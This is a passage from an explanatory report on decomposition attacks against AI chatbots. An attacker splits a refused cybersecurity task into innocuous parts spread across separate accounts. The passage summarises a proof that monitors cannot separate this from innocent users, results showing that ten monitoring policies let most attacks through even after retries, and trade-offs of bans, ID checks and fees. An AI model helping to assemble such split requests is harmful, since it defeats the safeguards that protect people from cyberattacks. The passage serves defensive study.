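Both systems assume that requests that fit together probably come from the same attacker. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that this assumption can fail in a way no monitor can detect. Two of them had also worked on TwinGate.

Suppose three accounts each ask the reading-club chatbot one question: who had a key, who left the table, and who knew about the will. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers in a notebook, or three club members might each be curious about one detail and never share the answers. The chatbot's log would show the same words, accounts and times in either case.

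A monitor's decisions depend only on the log and any random numbers it uses, so if these are the same in both worlds, its decisions are too. It must therefore either give the attacker all three answers in the first world or refuse a harmless reader in the second. Embeddings, risk scores and the chatbot's draft answers do not help, because the operator computes them from the same requests. To tell the two worlds apart, the operator would need to know who combines the answers, which happens outside the service.

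Some real logs may still be unambiguous under the proof. Attackers may reuse phrases or payment details, or send requests at telling times, and the proof allows a monitor to use any such clue in the log. How much a provider must give up for protection depends on how closely harmless users resemble the attacker.

For the worst case, in which the attacker's requests look exactly like harmless ones for the same things, Sun and colleagues calculated the lowest possible attack success rate with one attempt per part:

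lowest success rate = 1 − B/D

B is the number of matching harmless requests the operator is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Stopping a task requires blocking only one of its parts, so the operator chooses the part that the fewest harmless users request. D is the sum of these minimum counts over all tasks. Because the operator can't tell the attacker's request from the matching harmless ones, it can't block the attacker's half the time without also blocking the others at the same rate.

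In the researchers' data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 matching requests, or 17.5%. A limit of 1% allows 114 blocks, so the lowest success rate is 1 − 114/1,998 = 94.3%. This assumes the operator protects all tasks equally. If it protected only the tasks that require the fewest blocks, it could stop a quarter of all tasks by blocking 2.2% of the matching requests.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The researchers then tested real policies on synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. A task qualified if commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, and the guarded model supplied each part when asked for it separately. The final set had 91 tasks with 365 parts.

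For these parts, the researchers collected 11,393 matched harmless requests, which ask for the same working piece of code in an innocent context. They checked each match by running the code the model returned. They also rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so a policy could not succeed just by recognising the attacker's wording. Each policy could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

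Each of the ten policies failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits. The table shows results for seven of them on the tasks set aside for the main evaluation, with one attempt per part.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Language model judging a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
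| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Matching requests to known task parts | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of what each request provides, pooled over all users | 0% | 22.3% |

TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked nothing because the researchers found no useful threshold for either within the limits. On 11 task families that were new to the defences, the policies within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them after one retry.

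The results for individual systems are weaker evidence than the proof. In four of the policies, including the clustering monitor, the researchers used a language model with only 2 billion parameters as the judge. The judge also read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the matched requests the actual question came later. The policy in the last row had neither problem but still had to block 22.3% of the matched requests to stop every attack.

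Whether 22.3% is too much depends on how rare such requests are. In one of the researchers' simulations, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. Blocking 22.3% of them would affect only about 0.014% of harmless requests, which some operators might accept to prevent a catastrophe. But the burden would fall on a few people, probably security engineers, who need these answers. Public data do not show how common such requests are in real traffic, and no operator has the exact knowledge that this policy assumes.

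### When grouping works

Grouping works best when the operator can reliably link the attacker's requests. A hypothetical monitor that could identify who combined the answers would stop every attack without blocking any harmless request. TurnGate, the monitor that checks whether an answer completes a task, comes closer to this ideal when the whole task stays in one conversation.

It can also work when the harmless users are familiar. In Sun and colleagues' most favourable case, harmless requests for a task part kept coming from the same recognisable accounts, while the attacker used new ones. The operator could then stop every first attempt by blocking requests from unfamiliar accounts, but would lose 0.8% of the matched requests. When every harmless user was also new, the loss was 17.5%. A company that runs a chatbot for its own staff is closer to the first case, and a free public chatbot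 is closer to the second.

Even in the favourable case, retries raised the lowest possible attack success rate under the 1% limit from zero to 37% with two attempts per part and to 92% with sixteen. The increase depends on how the operator counts refusals of harmless users, who also retry. These figures count each refused retry as another blocked request. If the operator instead counts each harmless user once, and only if every attempt fails, retries do not change the lowest possible success rate.

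To achieve that result, a policy has to refuse the same thing every time, however the attacker words it, and the tested policies did not. In one set of trials, the policy that matches requests to known task parts stopped every attack on the first attempt, but 99% succeeded after one retry. In a separate simulation, an automated attacker that learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never adapted.

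### Account bans

A ban stops an attacker only if a new account is hard to get. In the BSD study, Brown and colleagues point out that switching accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual. They also cite a cyber-espionage campaign whose attackers split their work into requests that each looked plausible on their own. Anthropic disrupted the campaign in 2025, partly by banning the accounts involved, so bans can work against capable groups.

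Wrongful bans are the main drawback of linking requests. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless users and 21% of attackers. With a million harmless users and 100 attackers, banning everyone it flags would remove 10,000 harmless users and 21 attackers. A banned user may lose saved work or a tool needed for a job, so bans need a higher threshold than refusals do, and users need a way to appeal.

Anthropic has tied appeals to identity checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, the new policy applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. A user the filter flagged by mistake may therefore have to give up more privacy than users who were never flagged.

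### Identity checks and the cost of a new account

An identity check can link accounts held by the same person. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check requires a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, carries it out. According to SC Media, the data can include a template of the user's face, and users have criticised Persona's data retention rules.

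The check also shuts some people out. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents, so someone waiting for a replacement passport might fail it. Others, such as a journalist's source or a patient with an embarrassing question, may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

To stop a decomposition attack, the operator has to record which accounts belong to the same person and combine their requests, as well as checking an ID once. This is more intrusive than confirming a name. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is. A privacy-preserving credential might reduce the conflict with privacy by proving that two accounts have the same owner without revealing who that is. Sun and colleagues list such credentials among the possible remedies but did not test them.

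Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that OpenAI lets each physical ID verify only one developer organisation every 90 days. Verifying five organisations would take five IDs, or 360 days with one. The rule covers developers who want OpenAI's advanced models. An attacker could still recruit other people to verify accounts.

Services that resell access weaken these checks, because the model's developer may see thousands of users as one business account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to screen services that offer direct access to its models, starting on November 20.

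A fee or deposit for each new account is less intrusive than an ID check, though a card payment also reveals a name. If an account costs $20 and an attack needs five parts from five accounts, the attacker pays $100, while an ordinary user pays $20. If each part takes four attempts, each from a new account, the attacker pays $400. That would deter casual misuse but do little to stop a well-funded group. Even a $20 fee would exclude many students and people in poorer countries.

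An operator could instead keep new accounts free but withhold the most sensitive functions until an account has some history. This resembles the rule that worked when harmless users were familiar. But withholding functions makes newcomers wait, and attackers can prepare accounts in advance.

### Controls on how answers are used

An operator can also limit what people can do with the answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting each answer into a risk category and releasing it only to users with the matching verification. Anthropic applies a similar idea to a whole model by restricting access to Mythos.

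This works well for answers that are dangerous by themselves. The answers sought in a decomposition attack are not dangerous individually, so the category would have to be wide enough to include ordinary questions about the same subject. Many harmless users would then have to prove that they need the answer, which may be harder for independent researchers than for employees of large institutions.

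Operators have more control when the model acts as an agent. They can make it run code in an isolated environment, restrict its tools, and check what a program does before letting it reach other computers. Watching a program run also gives them evidence that is not in the text of the requests. But it shows them more of the user's work, and isolation can block legitimate jobs that need outside systems. Isolation also offers no protection once a user copies a text answer out of the chat and combines it with others elsewhere.
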